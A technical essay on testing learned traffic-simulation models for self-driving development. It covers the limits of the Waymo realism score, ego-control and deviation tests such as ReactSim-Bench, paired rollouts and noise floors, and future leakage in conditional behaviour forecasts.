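On the 2025 version of the metric, an exact copy of the recording scores 0.8330, and agents that keep their last speed and heading score 0.3985 (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*). *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model and between 0.7731 and 0.7864 for eight others. The best learned models therefore score about nine tenths of the way from constant velocity to an exact copy, and the top five are within 0.0013 of one another. SUMO, a rule-based simulator, scored 0.653 using fewer than 100 adjustable parameters (Liang, 2025, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*).

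Some teams now train models directly on the realism score. Ahmadi and colleagues start from SMART, a model that chooses each movement from a fixed vocabulary. They generate a group of rollouts, recompute the group's score with each rollout left out in turn, and reward each rollout according to how much the score drops without it. They prefer this to rewarding closeness to the recorded path because an agent that gets into danger during a rollout should respond to the danger, not swerve back to its recorded path. In the comparison by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, SMART scores 0.7814 and the fine-tuned model scores 0.7857. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* describes SMART-R1, another method aimed at raising the score, which took first place on the leaderboard with 0.7858.

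When a model is optimised for a realism score, a higher score shows that its rollouts match the recorded features more closely. It is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a new planner, because the optimisation rewards only what the score measures.

### A driver who copies people but never errs

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, the researcher Daphne Cornelisse recomputed the realism score for artificial drivers whose quality is known in advance, using only scenes with no recorded collisions or road departures. An exact copy of the human trajectories scored 0.820, and a policy that moved at random scored 0.454. Random driving therefore received more than half the score of an exact copy.

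Cornelisse then added false collisions to the exact copy. Adding one collision to each of the 32 rollouts lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. The loss of 0.25 is the full weight of the collision feature in the version Cornelisse analysed, and road departures have the same weight. But adding a collision at every time step of a single rollout barely changed the score, because the server checks only whether a rollout contains a collision.

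For the main experiment, Cornelisse took 5,000 random scenes and built a driver that follows the human trajectories exactly, except that it never collides or leaves the road. This driver scored about 0.72, which would rank it roughly 35th of 36 on the leaderboard, although the leaderboard uses different scenes. It loses points for not reproducing the collisions in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and the road departures in 16.3%. Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the dataset records ordinary driving.

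If the log contains one mislabelled collision, a simulated agent that collides at every step can get a higher realism score than one that never collides.

Waymo built the benchmark to measure distribution matching, as Cornelisse acknowledges in a footnote, and did not present it as a test of whether a driving policy is fit for the road. A driver who never errs should lose points on a measure of distribution matching. Montali and colleagues make the same argument about entries that minimise collisions, because distracted drivers exist and a poor planner should collide with them in simulation. That argument holds for simulators in general.

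However, the defence is weaker for this dataset. If most of the recorded collisions are labelling errors, a model that reproduces them has learned measurement noise rather than human distraction. The aim of matching a distribution also does not justify leaving out timing, because a distribution over traffic scenes includes when events happen.

Real models show the same conflict between realism and avoiding collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares an imitation model with policies that learned by driving among copies of themselves. The imitation model had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often. The self-play policies scored 0.68, or 0.725 when training also kept them close to human data. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied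 safety and traffic rules while a model was choosing its movements. The collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7611. Wang and colleagues also measured the behaviour of every moving agent in the scene because, they note, the benchmark scores only selected agents.

### Taking the ego vehicle away from the model

In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested how the score changes when the traffic model no longer drives the ego vehicle. Their opening illustration resembles the running example. In the recording, the ego stops at a junction when the light turns yellow. When TrafficBots V1.5, a learned traffic model, controls every vehicle, the ego drives through without slowing. When the ego instead repeats its recorded motion and the model controls only the other vehicles, the car behind fails to react and drives into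 the ego.

They ran the same comparison on 4,393 scenes, a tenth of the dataset's evaluation scenes, because the score takes a lot of computation. For each scene they generated one set of 32 rollouts in which the model moved everyone, and another in which the ego kept to its recorded path and the model moved the rest. Write M for the realism score of the first set and M̂ for that of the second. The basic measure is

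ΔM = M − M̂

A positive ΔM means that the score drops when the model loses control of the ego. But in the second set the ego matches the recording perfectly, which raises that set's average score. Schofield and colleagues therefore compute a second difference, ΔM_sim, by scoring only the other agents. They also keep ΔM because, they say, ΔM_sim does not count collisions between another agent and the ego.

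The simulation confusion rate is the share of scenes where either ΔM or ΔM_sim exceeds a threshold τ, meaning that the traffic became less realistic once the ego followed its recorded path. The policy confusion rate is the share where ΔM_sim is below −τ, meaning that the traffic became more realistic. Schofield and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had been driving the ego badly. Their main threshold is 0.05, which was then the gap between TrafficBots V1.5 and the leader of the Waymo leaderboard.

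The score hardly changed in most scenes, but it changed a great deal in a sizeable minority. The effect also depended on which agents were scored. Waymo's standard selection can leave out road users that matter to the ego, so Schofield and colleagues added agents labelled in an existing dataset as having influenced the ego's driving. For TrafficBots V1.5, the average ΔM_sim was 0.025 for the standard agents and 0.042 for these causally linked ones, 68% higher. The agents' distance from their recorded positions did not show the same pattern, so they attribute the difference mainly to the interaction features.

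With both groups scored together, the simulation confusion rate was 24.8%, compared with 16.7% for the standard agents alone. This means that in about a quarter of scenes, the model's traffic became clearly less realistic when the ego drove as it had in the log. Lowering the threshold to 0.035 raised the combined rate to 29.5%. Even the combined set may miss the car behind the ego, because drivers often influence the car behind them without being influenced by it. Schofield and colleagues assume that influence usually runs both ways, which is more plausible for two cars merging than for one car following another.

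They also compared TrafficBots V1.5 with two other models, GUMP and SMART, after training each for the same number of passes through the Waymo data. These figures are for the standard agents at a threshold of 0.05. The last row shows a repair they tried on TrafficBots V1.5.

| Model | Realism score | ΔM | ΔM_sim | Simulation confusion | Policy confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 16.7% | 6.4% |
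| GUMP | 0.702 | 0.079 | 0.038 | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| SMART | 0.746 | −0.003 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 7.2% | 0.3% |

GUMP has a higher realism score than TrafficBots V1.5, but its simulation confusion rate is more than twice as high. Ranking by realism would therefore place GUMP above TrafficBots V1.5, even though GUMP performs worse when it does not control the ego vehicle. SMART has the best results on both measures.

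Schofield and colleagues define the two columns of averages as averages of absolute differences, so that rises and falls don't cancel out. But SMART's ΔM is −0.003, and an average of absolute values can't be negative, so at least that entry must have been calculated some other way. The confusion rates are easier to interpret because they count scenes.

### Control dropout

Schofield and colleagues attribute the differences to how the models were trained. TrafficBots V1.5 and GUMP trained in closed loop while moving all the agents themselves. Under those conditions, a model can do well by generating movements that fit together, and it is never trained to respond to a vehicle whose movements don't fit. SMART trained in open loop, on recorded motion that it did not generate. Closed-loop training is a standard remedy for accumulating errors, but it may have made TrafficBots V1.5 and GUMP worse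 at responding to a vehicle they don't control.

Three models that differ in many ways are weak evidence for this explanation. The control dropout experiment is stronger evidence because it changes only how a single model is trained. During closed-loop training, each agent has a 10% chance of following its recorded trajectory instead of the model's output, so the model must learn to move the remaining agents around vehicles it does not control.

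After ten passes through the data, the simulation confusion rate of TrafficBots V1.5 fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, and ΔM_sim fell from 0.025 to 0.007. The realism score, which is the leaderboard metric, also fell slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the change.

As a side effect, the method may teach the model to give way too readily, because the replayed vehicles it trains among never give way. Neither the realism score nor the difference metrics test for this directly.

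### When a changed score is legitimate

Making the ego follow its recorded path is an intervention on the model. That path is the only one for which the log contains a real response to compare with, so the test is fair, but a lower score does not always mean the model made a mistake.

Suppose the model's own ego stops at the yellow light in half the rollouts and drives on in the other half. Suppose also that real followers brake 90% of the time when the ego stops and 2% of the time when it drives on, and that the model has learned both rates correctly. The simulated follower then brakes in 46% of rollouts when the model drives the ego, and in 90% when the ego stops as recorded. If the recorded follower braked, making the ego stop as recorded raises the probability of the follower's recorded behaviour from 0.46 to 0.90. If the recorded follower was one of the 10% who did not brake, that probability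 falls from 0.54 to 0.10, even though the model is correct.

Even a perfect model would therefore have some scenes that count as simulation confusion and others that count as policy confusion. In the latter, the score would rise because the recorded ego path removes uncertainty, not because the model had driven the ego badly. Over many scenes like this one, the gains should outweigh the losses, because the average probability of the recorded behaviour rises from 0.47 to 0.82. If a model's traffic becomes less realistic on average, unusual drivers cannot explain the decline. Chance differences between two sets of 32 rollouts are probably a minor factor, since SMART crossed the 0.05 threshold in so few scenes.

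Hidden common causes complicate the comparison. In the earlier example of the unrecorded hazard, followers braked 83% of the time in the log but would brake only 63.5% behind a planner. A developer needs a model that gives the 63.5%, but Schofield and colleagues compare the simulated traffic with the log, so a model that reproduces the 83% will score higher in their test.

A small difference doesn't prove that the agents respond well either. If an agent ignores the ego, its speed, acceleration and position on the road have the same distribution in both sets of rollouts, and only its distance from the ego and its collisions with the ego can change. If the ego stops directly in front of such an agent, the resulting crash should show up in ΔM, but in scenes without a conflict the difference stays near zero. SMART's low confusion rates could mean that its agents respond well to the recorded ego,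 or that few of the scenes required a response.

The test also covers only one ego path per scene. At the junction, the recorded ego brakes at the later moment, so a follower that stops safely behind it may only have learned when cars usually stop there. To find out whether the follower would also stop for an ego that brakes two seconds earlier, a tester has to move the ego off its recorded path. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues do this by having an independent planner control the ego. Once the ego departs from the log, the log no longer contains a real response to compare with the follower's.

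## Making the ego vehicle deviate and measuring the response

Even without a real response to compare with, a tester can measure whether and how strongly the simulated follower responds. The tester runs the same traffic model twice from the same moment, once with the ego on its recorded path and once with it deviating. Any difference in the follower's behaviour comes either from the deviation or from chance, so the tester has to distinguish between the two.

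### Choosing a scene and a deviation

A deviation is a weak test if the other road users can safely ignore it. Liu, Niedoba and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind on 1,440 recorded scenes in *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation*. They slowed one vehicle so that it covered only half its recorded path in four seconds, and let a traffic model move everyone else. One of their models planned all movements at the start and received no further information about the slowed vehicle, yet it produced only 5.2 collisions with that vehicle per 100 simulations. About 95% of the simulations therefore had no such collision even though the model could not respond, and a collision count cannot separate good models from bad ones in those cases.

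Zhang and colleagues set three requirements for the ego vehicle's new path in ReactSim-Bench. It must differ clearly from the recorded path. It must be physically possible and stay on the road. It must also lead to a collision or near miss if other road users repeat their recorded motion, while leaving them a reasonable way to avoid it.

That last condition rules out some deviations. Suppose the ego and its follower are both travelling at 10 m/s, 5 metres apart, and the ego brakes at 8 m/s². The ego stops in 6.25 metres, while a driver who needs a second to react covers 10 metres before braking. That leaves the follower 1.25 metres (5 + 6.25 − 10) to stop in, which no car can do, so a collision would not show that the traffic model responded incorrectly. With the 19-metre gap of the running example, the same driver has about 15 metres left and can stop by braking at 3.3 m/s².

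### Pairing the rollouts

The baseline run and the deviated run must be identical up to the deviation. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes making such comparisons in a simulated physical environment by saving the simulation at a chosen moment, restoring it twice and changing one thing in one of the copies.

The saved state of a traffic simulation has to include more than positions and speeds. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restores earlier moments of failed drives to test whether the same driving policy would have succeeded with a more cautious or more aggressive style. It saves the simulator's state and the internal memory of every vehicle's network. Without that memory, a vehicle might behave differently after the restart even if nothing else had changed.

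The random draws should match too. A traffic model gives each possible movement a probability, and the simulator uses a random number to pick one. At each step, Wei and colleagues draw one number u between 0 and 1 for each vehicle and use it in every branch:

movement = F⁻¹(u; probabilities in this branch)

The function F⁻¹ divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per movement, each as long as that movement's probability, and returns the movement whose segment contains u. Each vehicle needs its own random numbers because, if all vehicles drew from one shared sequence, an extra draw for one would shift the numbers for every vehicle after it.

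Matching the draws makes the comparison more precise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the follower's speed across seeds (the starting values of the random number generator), and ρ the correlation between its speeds in two runs that share a seed. The average difference over n pairs then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 0.5 m/s and 32 pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.125 m/s if the seeds are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 0.056 m/s if ρ = 0.8. Reaching 0.056 m/s with unrelated seeds would take five times as many rollouts.

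The match weakens once the branches diverge. Suppose the follower can speed up, hold its speed or brake, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the baseline and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 after the deviation. Only a fifth of the probability has moved, from speeding up to braking, but with a shared u the chosen movement changes in 40% of draws, because the range of u that selects holding speed has also shifted. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) analyses this problem for language models. In one of its simulations with 32 options, sharing the random number preserved the original choice 41% of the time, although 82% was possible. The paper recommends maximal coupling, which reaches 82% but needs the probabilities from both branches at every draw.

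*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses another method, Gumbel-max sampling. If this were applied to traffic, a follower that braked in the baseline would also brake in the deviated branch, unless some other movement had become more likely relative to braking.

These choices change individual pairs of rollouts but not the average effect over many seeds, because each branch still draws from its own correct probabilities. A tester therefore shouldn't treat one pair as evidence of what a particular driver would have done.

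### The noise floor

Before comparing anything, the tester should run the baseline twice with the same seed to check that the results match, because some simulators give different results for identical inputs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces such differences to parallel processing, communication delays and variation in how long a neural network takes to run. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeats identical driving tests at a simulated T-junction, measures how much the road users' paths vary, and sets a tolerance for that variation.

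Next, the tester keeps the ego on its recorded path, runs many rollouts that differ only in their random seed, and measures how much the follower's speed varies between them. This variation is the noise floor, the difference that chance produces when the ego does not deviate.

Paired rollouts also need this comparison. A tiny change in the ego's position can change which movement a random draw selects, and the two branches may then drift apart as if they had different seeds. The deviation caused that difference, but the follower wasn't responding to the braking in any useful sense. Over many seeds, such accidental differences should largely cancel out, while a real response shifts the average in one direction.

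### An example with three levels of braking

The results in this example are invented. The test starts three seconds before the recorded braking, with both cars travelling at 10 m/s, 19 metres apart. In the baseline, the ego vehicle holds its speed for those three seconds. In the deviations, it brakes for two seconds at 1, 2 or 4 m/s² and then holds its new speed. The tester runs 32 rollouts for each condition and measures the follower's speed at the end of the third second.

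In the baseline, that speed averages 10 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s across seeds. The average speeds of two sets of 32 baseline rollouts with different seeds would therefore differ by less than 0.25 m/s about 95% of the time. The tester uses 0.25 m/s as the noise floor for three traffic models.

| Ego's braking | Ego's final speed | Follower slows by, model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
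| 1 m/s² | 8 m/s | 1.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 6 m/s | 2.6 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 2 m/s | 6.0 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 5.5 m/s |

Model A's response is well above the noise floor at every braking level and grows with the braking, while model B's never rises above the noise floor. After the hardest braking, model B's follower is about 3 metres behind the ego and closing at nearly 8 m/s, so it will hit the ego within half a second. After the two gentler levels, the gap is still about 15 and 11 metres, so a tester who counted only collisions would find no fault with model B at those levels.

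Model C responds only to the hardest braking. It would score almost as high as model A in a test that used only that level, so tests should vary the size of the deviation. Determining whether people would also ignore the gentler braking requires data on human drivers.

A response below the noise floor may still be real, since more rollouts would lower the floor. If the paired runs have a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error on the average difference is only about 0.11 m/s, so model B's 0.2 m/s may be a real effect. It would still be negligible compared with the ego's slowdown of 8 m/s.

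The last step is to check road users that the deviation should not affect, such as a car driving away on the far side of a central barrier. Its speed should change by no more than the noise floor at all three levels. If it slows whenever the ego brakes, the random draws may not match between runs, or the model may be treating the ego's braking as a sign of a hazard that would make everyone brake. A second car behind the follower would be a poor choice for this check, because it has a good reason to slow down when the follower does.

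Wei and colleagues compare each of the other vehicles with the same vehicle in the baseline. They reject a new driving style if any of them collides or leaves the road when it did not in the baseline, or does so earlier. Comparing only total counts could miss a new collision if another vehicle avoided one. They also repeat the baseline and the best retry with new random numbers and discard the result if the success does not recur.

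### How ReactSim-Bench makes the ego deviate

ReactSim-Bench is the largest such test discussed here, although it covers only part of the procedure. Zhang and colleagues began with nuPlan scenes in which other vehicles were close enough to interact with the ego. They ran a pretrained planner, Diffusion Planner, 16 times in each scene. They removed its navigation instructions and raised its sampling temperature, which makes its proposed paths more varied.

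An automatic filter then removed any path that stayed too close to the log, left the drivable area, broke physical limits or involved too little interaction. It also removed paths on which the ego vehicle drove into stationary or slow vehicles. Finally, people examined the remaining paths, kept one suitable path per scene and dropped scenes that had none.

The resulting 2,636 scenes fall into three classes. In 937 of them the deviation is longitudinal: the ego follows roughly its recorded route but at different speeds, as in the early-braking example. In 900 it is lateral, such as a lane change or a different merging position. In the other 799 it is directional, such as a different turn. Replaying the other road users led to a collision with the ego in 83.46% of the scenes. In 98.14%, at least one vehicle came within half a second of hitting it.

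Each test gives the traffic model one second of history and then runs for eight seconds, with the ego fixed to its new path. The model moves up to 63 of the nearest road users and does not know where the ego will go. Zhang and colleagues measure seven things:

- **At-fault collisions with the ego.** They count the vehicles per scene that hit the ego and are to blame. A vehicle is to blame if its front bumper hits the ego, if the ego is stationary or if the vehicle has already left the road. It is not to blame if it is stationary itself or if the ego is behind it.
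- **Risky approaches.** They count the vehicles per scene whose time to collision with the ego, the gap divided by the closing speed, falls below 0.5 seconds.
- **Collisions between other road users,** as a share of all their time steps.
- **Time off the road,** judged by the vehicle's centre point.
- **Wrong-way driving,** as the share of vehicles that drive against the lane direction for at least half a second.
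- **Impossible acceleration,** as the share of steps with a change of speed above 6 m/s² in either direction.
- **Impossible steering,** as the share of steps with a turn tighter than a radius of about 3.3 metres.

They trained six models on the same nuPlan data. MTR is a motion prediction model. CTG and VBD are diffusion models, which generate movement by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. SMART, CATK and TrajTok choose from a vocabulary of short movements. CATK is SMART after the closed-loop fine-tuning described in the background section. All six updated their plans twice a second.

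| Model | At-fault collisions with ego | Risky approaches | Other collisions | Off road | Wrong way | Impossible acceleration | Impossible steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | 1.538 | 2.25% | 0.18% | 0.80% | 0.16% | 2.51% |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.582 | 3.29% | 2.67% | 2.83% | 0.64% | 14.29% |
| CTG | 0.620 | 0.948 | 4.88% | 2.95% | 2.10% | 10.87% | 7.08% |
| VBD | 0.228 | 0.471 | 3.19% | 1.03% | 2.35% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
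| SMART | 0.142 | 0.398 | 2.23% | 0.68% | 1.09% | 9.74% | 4.83% |
| CATK | 0.143 | 0.403 | 2.22% | 0.69% | 1.13% | 10.25% | 5.02% |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.417 | 2.23% | 0.61% | 1.03% | 3.23% | 3.93% |

Every learned model responds to some extent. SMART, CATK and TrajTok have about 86% fewer at-fault collisions than replay, while CTG has 37% fewer. In one scene, the ego merges from a ramp earlier than in the log, so the car behind has to make room. When TrajTok controls that car, it brakes in time. With CATK, the car slows down too little and hits the ego. With CTG, it stays close to its recorded motion and also hits the ego.

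Some of SMART's vehicles may be avoiding the ego with braking that no car could manage. They accelerate or brake at more than 6 m/s² in nearly one step in ten, which vehicles in the log almost never do. TrajTok has just as few collisions with a third as many accelerations that large, so extreme braking probably doesn't explain most of the improvement over replay.

A bad model can also score well on these metrics. Montali and colleagues warn that road users that never move can reduce a collision rate to zero. In ReactSim-Bench, a stationary vehicle is never at fault and none of the seven measures rewards progress, so a model that brought all traffic to a gentle halt would score well on most of them. Collision rates can also change easily with a model's settings. On a set of busy scenes in *Apollo World*, the rate of collisions with the ego was 3.8% by default, 2.1% with the most conservative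 setting for the other vehicles and 15.6% with the most aggressive one.

### Why better realism did not always mean a better response

Zhang and colleagues also ran the six models in the usual way, with each model moving the ego as well as the other traffic, and measured how closely the traffic matched the log. The table gives the kinematic likelihood, which is the part of the realism score that covers speed and acceleration, and the average distance from the recorded positions.

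| Model | Collisions, model moves the ego | Collisions, ego deviates | Average distance from log | Kinematic likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.0781 | 0.1457 | 2.55 m | 0.238 |
| CTG | 0.2527 | 0.6195 | 1.94 m | 0.272 |
| VBD | 0.0819 | 0.2276 | 1.16 m | 0.298 |
| SMART | 0.0125 | 0.1419 | 0.80 m | 0.351 |
| CATK | 0.0095 | 0.1426 | 0.80 m | 0.365 |
| TrajTok | 0.0099 | 0.1407 | 0.83 m | 0.365 |

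They point out that MTR matches the log less well than CTG but has less than a quarter as many at-fault collisions when the ego vehicle deviates. They also note that CATK matches the log slightly better than SMART but does slightly worse when the ego deviates.

The CATK comparison is weak because it rests on a difference of about two collisions over 2,636 scenes, 376 (a rate of 0.1426) against 374 (0.1419). If collisions occurred independently, chance alone would shift such a total by about 19 in either direction. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated seeds or confidence intervals, so we can't tell how much the rates vary between runs. The result suggests that CATK's closer match to the log brought no noticeable improvement in its response. That would make sense, because its fine-tuning rewards staying near the recording and never includes an ego vehicle that leaves it.

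The MTR comparison involves a much larger difference, but it depends on one unusual model. Without MTR, the models that match the log best also respond best, apart from near-ties among the top three. MTR's vehicles spend about four times as much time off the road as SMART's and often steer in impossible ways, so some may miss the ego only because they have drifted out of its path. MTR also has more risky approaches than VBD, despite having fewer collisions. The benchmark shows that realism can be a misleading guide to how well a model responds, but six models are too few to show how often this happens.

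Liu and colleagues found a starker conflict between matching the log and avoiding collisions. In ordinary prediction, their model that planned everything at the start came closest to the log, with an average error of 0.39 metres, compared with 0.69 metres for a version that made a new plan at every step. When one vehicle slowed down unexpectedly, the model that planned once produced 5.2 collisions per 100 simulations, and the version that replanned produced 1.4.

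### How often the agents update their plans

That conflict arises because a follower can respond to the ego only when the follower makes a new plan. At 10 m/s, a follower that replans every two seconds may travel 20 metres before responding, which is more than the 19-metre gap in the running example. Replanning twice a second reduces this distance to 5 metres, and replanning ten times a second reduces it to 1 metre.

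Zhang and colleagues varied the interval between updates and found that updating more than once a second generally reduced collisions and risky approaches, though not equally for every model. Frequent updates also let a model's errors build up, as they probably did for the Wayformer baseline in the previous section. When the model also moves the ego vehicle, nothing unexpected happens, so frequent updates have only this disadvantage and slower updates can raise a realism score.

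The accumulated errors may also weaken the response later in a rollout. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares ego drivers trained among reactive traffic with those trained among replayed traffic. With the most frequent updates, every half second, the overall advantage of reactive traffic shrank, and the ego trained among replayed traffic did better between the fourth and sixth seconds. The suggested reason is that simulated agents may drift or become passive over time. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measures the trained ego, not the simulated agents, but it is a reason to measure responses late in a rollout as well as early.

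A tester should use the same update interval for the baseline and the deviation, and report that interval with the result. Otherwise, a model might appear to respond better only because it had more chances to respond.

### What the rise in collisions can show

SMART has 0.0125 at-fault collisions per scene (about 33 in the whole test) when it moves the ego vehicle itself, and 0.1419 (about 374) when the ego follows an imposed path. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a strong response is hard to learn by fitting logs.

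But between those figures, the model loses control of the ego and the ego also takes a path chosen to cause conflict. Even a model that responded exactly as people do might have more collisions on the harder path. To separate the two effects, a tester could add a third condition in which the ego is outside the model's control but follows its recorded path. Any rise in collisions from the first condition to this one would come from the loss of control, and any further rise from this one to the second would come from the deviation.

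Other researchers can run this comparison because Zhang and colleagues have published the deviated ego paths, and the original nuPlan scenes contain the recorded ones. When Schofield and colleagues tested SMART on Waymo scenes, its realism score hardly changed under that third condition. Most of SMART's rise in collisions therefore probably comes from the deviation, although their test used different data and a different measure.

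It is also unclear how many of the remaining collisions a human driver would have avoided. The manual check was meant to exclude unavoidable conflicts, but no one has driven these scenes for comparison. Scenes where all six models collide would be a good place to look for unavoidable conflicts that the check missed.

The ego follows its imposed path without reacting to traffic. If it merges and the car behind fails to make room, it continues into the gap, whereas many planners would brake or turn back. The collision counts may therefore be higher than in a simulation with a working planner. The advantage of a fixed path is that every traffic model faces the same ego. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues let an independent planner drive the ego and report that their traffic remains physically plausible. This setup is closer to how developers use a simulator, but a careful planner can hide a poor traffic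 response by avoiding the collision it would have caused.

The test may also be easier because its deviations come from Diffusion Planner, which learned from human driving. Even its more varied paths are likely to resemble things people do, such as merging a little earlier or taking another turn, and the traffic models' training data probably includes similar manoeuvres. A faulty planner might instead brake hard on an empty road or hesitate halfway through a turn, and good results on ReactSim-Bench give little assurance about those cases. Testers could cover them by writing the deviations by hand, as in the example with three levels of braking, and making them larger until they exceed anything in the logs.

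## Testing whether agents react only to what they could have observed

The follower passes the braking test if, when the ego vehicle brakes early, it slows by more than the noise floor and stops without a collision. Its response is still wrong if it began a second before the ego braked, because a real driver can't respond to braking that hasn't happened yet. A simulated driver can do this if the traffic model receives the ego's whole path as an input or plans every vehicle's motion together. Future leakage occurs when an agent uses another vehicle's plan or later motion before the agent could have observed it.

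Leakage makes risky driving look safe. If the car behind has already made room when the planner cuts in, the simulator records a smooth merge, even though the same move on a real road might have caused hard braking or a crash.

An agent may slow early without any leakage, because drivers also anticipate from what they can see, such as a red light or a car drifting towards their lane. *CaFe* allows other agents to respond to anything a car has already done, but not to an instruction or plan it has yet to carry out. The timing of a single response therefore can't show whether a model leaks. The tester has to hold everything visible fixed, change only what is hidden, and check whether the agent moves differently.

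### Forecasts that take another car's future as given

Leakage entered driving research through a reasonable question. A planner choosing between manoeuvres wants to know how the car behind would respond to each. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a network to answer it. The network takes in the scene's history x and a complete future trajectory s_A for one vehicle, A, and estimates

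p(s_B | s_A, x)

the distribution of future trajectories for another vehicle, B. In 95% of the training examples s_A was the path that A went on to follow in the log. In the other 5% the researchers left it out, so that the same network could also forecast B without it.

Giving the model A's future reduced the average error in B's forecast position from 3.49 to 3.14 metres, or about 10%, across more than eight million pairs of vehicles. Tolstaya and colleagues also built an interactivity score, which measures how much information the two futures carry about each other. They used it to find scenes where one car yields to another in a turn or slows behind a braking car.

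The score is symmetric, so it is the same whichever car influenced the other. In one high-scoring pair, two cars slowed side by side because the traffic light had changed. Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish correlation from causation in such a case. They suggest first checking how likely A's proposed path is under the model. That check would catch paths unlike anything in the logs, but it would miss this pair because slowing for a light is ordinary.

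Planners still use such forecasts. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a common approach in which the planner samples several paths for the ego vehicle, forecasts how other road users would move for each, and picks the best path. The survey notes that the reported gains in accuracy come from supplying the ego's true future motion.

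### A plan is not an observation

In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) object that this kind of forecast treats the ego's plan as an observation. They demonstrate the problem with two cars on crossing paths, one driven by a person and one by a robot.

Both cars start 15 metres from the crossing point, the human at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. Whichever car would arrive sooner at its current speed has right of way and drives on, while the other aims to stop at the crossing point. The human has right of way at the start because it would arrive in 1.9 seconds and the robot in 3 seconds. The human follows the Intelligent Driver Model with a desired speed of 10 m/s, a time gap of 2 seconds, a standstill distance of 4 metres, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 1.5 m/s². At each 0.2-second step, the simulation adds a random acceleration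 with a standard deviation of 4 m/s², enough to change the speed by about 0.8 m/s.

The robot plans to go through without yielding. It accelerates at 5 m/s² for one second, reaches 10 m/s with 8 metres to go, and arrives after 1.8 seconds. A human who held 8 m/s would arrive less than a tenth of a second later, so one of them has to give way.

For the conditional forecast, Tang and colleagues assume that people drive both cars, and predict what the human car does given that the other car moves exactly as the robot plans to. They simulate the human car many times and weight each run by how probable the robot's movements would be if a person were driving the robot's car.

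These weights produce the error. When the robot is 8 metres away at 10 m/s, the plan holds that speed, as a person with right of way would, whereas the formula has a person without it brake at 9 m/s². Given the size of the random accelerations, a run in which the human car still has priority therefore gets about one-thirteenth the weight of one in which the human car has already given way. At the next step, with 6 metres left, the same calculation cuts that fraction by a further factor of about 3,000. Almost all the weight ends up on runs in which the human slowed down early.

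The conditional forecast therefore has the human yielding every time, and the two cars never collide. Tang and colleagues then simulated the robot carrying out its plan regardless. The human now responds only to what the robot has already done and starts braking much later. In some runs the human doesn't yield at all, and some runs end in a collision. A planner that relied on the conditional forecast would have judged the manoeuvre safe.

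In this example, both cars' positions and speeds are recorded, and the model of human driving is exactly right. The mistake is treating the robot's acceleration as evidence that the human had given way, when the robot would have accelerated anyway. Tang and colleagues recommend forecasting B under do(ego follows the plan) instead, which removes the factor for how a person would have driven the ego.

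### Why the leaking model scores better

When the ego's path is set by intervention, what B does in the first two seconds can't depend on what the ego does later. Tang and colleagues base a test on this that needs only recorded data. They apply it to Trajectron++, a forecasting model that accepts the ego's future path as input, using the nuScenes driving dataset.

They divide the ego's next six seconds into three segments of two seconds each, and measure how much each segment improves the forecast of the other road users' first two seconds. Their measure is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Let v(S) be the quality of the forecast when the model receives the true ego path in the set of segments S and substitute paths in the others. The value of segment j is then

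φⱼ = Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / (3 × C(2, |S|))

where the sum runs over the four possible sets S of the other two segments, and C(2, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In words, φⱼ is the average gain from adding segment j, whichever segments the model already has. The substitute paths come from a forecaster with no access to the ego's future. In a model without leakage, φ₂ and φ₃ should be close to zero.

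Trajectron++ uses the ego's path in two ways when it makes a forecast. It feeds the path into the forecast step by step, in the order of events. It also compresses the whole path into a summary that affects the forecast from the first step, so later parts of the path can influence earlier predictions. Tang and colleagues trained a second version without the summary. The table shows each version's likelihood error, which is lower when the model gives the recorded path a higher probability, and the Shapley values for that error.

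| Version of Trajectron++ | Error in likelihood | Improvement | φ₁ (0–2 s) | φ₂ (2–4 s) | φ₃ (4–6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ego future | 1.86 | – | – | – | – |
| Step by step, plus summary | 1.61 | 13.4% | 0.0636 | 0.0192 | 0.0179 |
| Step by step only | 1.77 | 4.84% | 0.0119 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |

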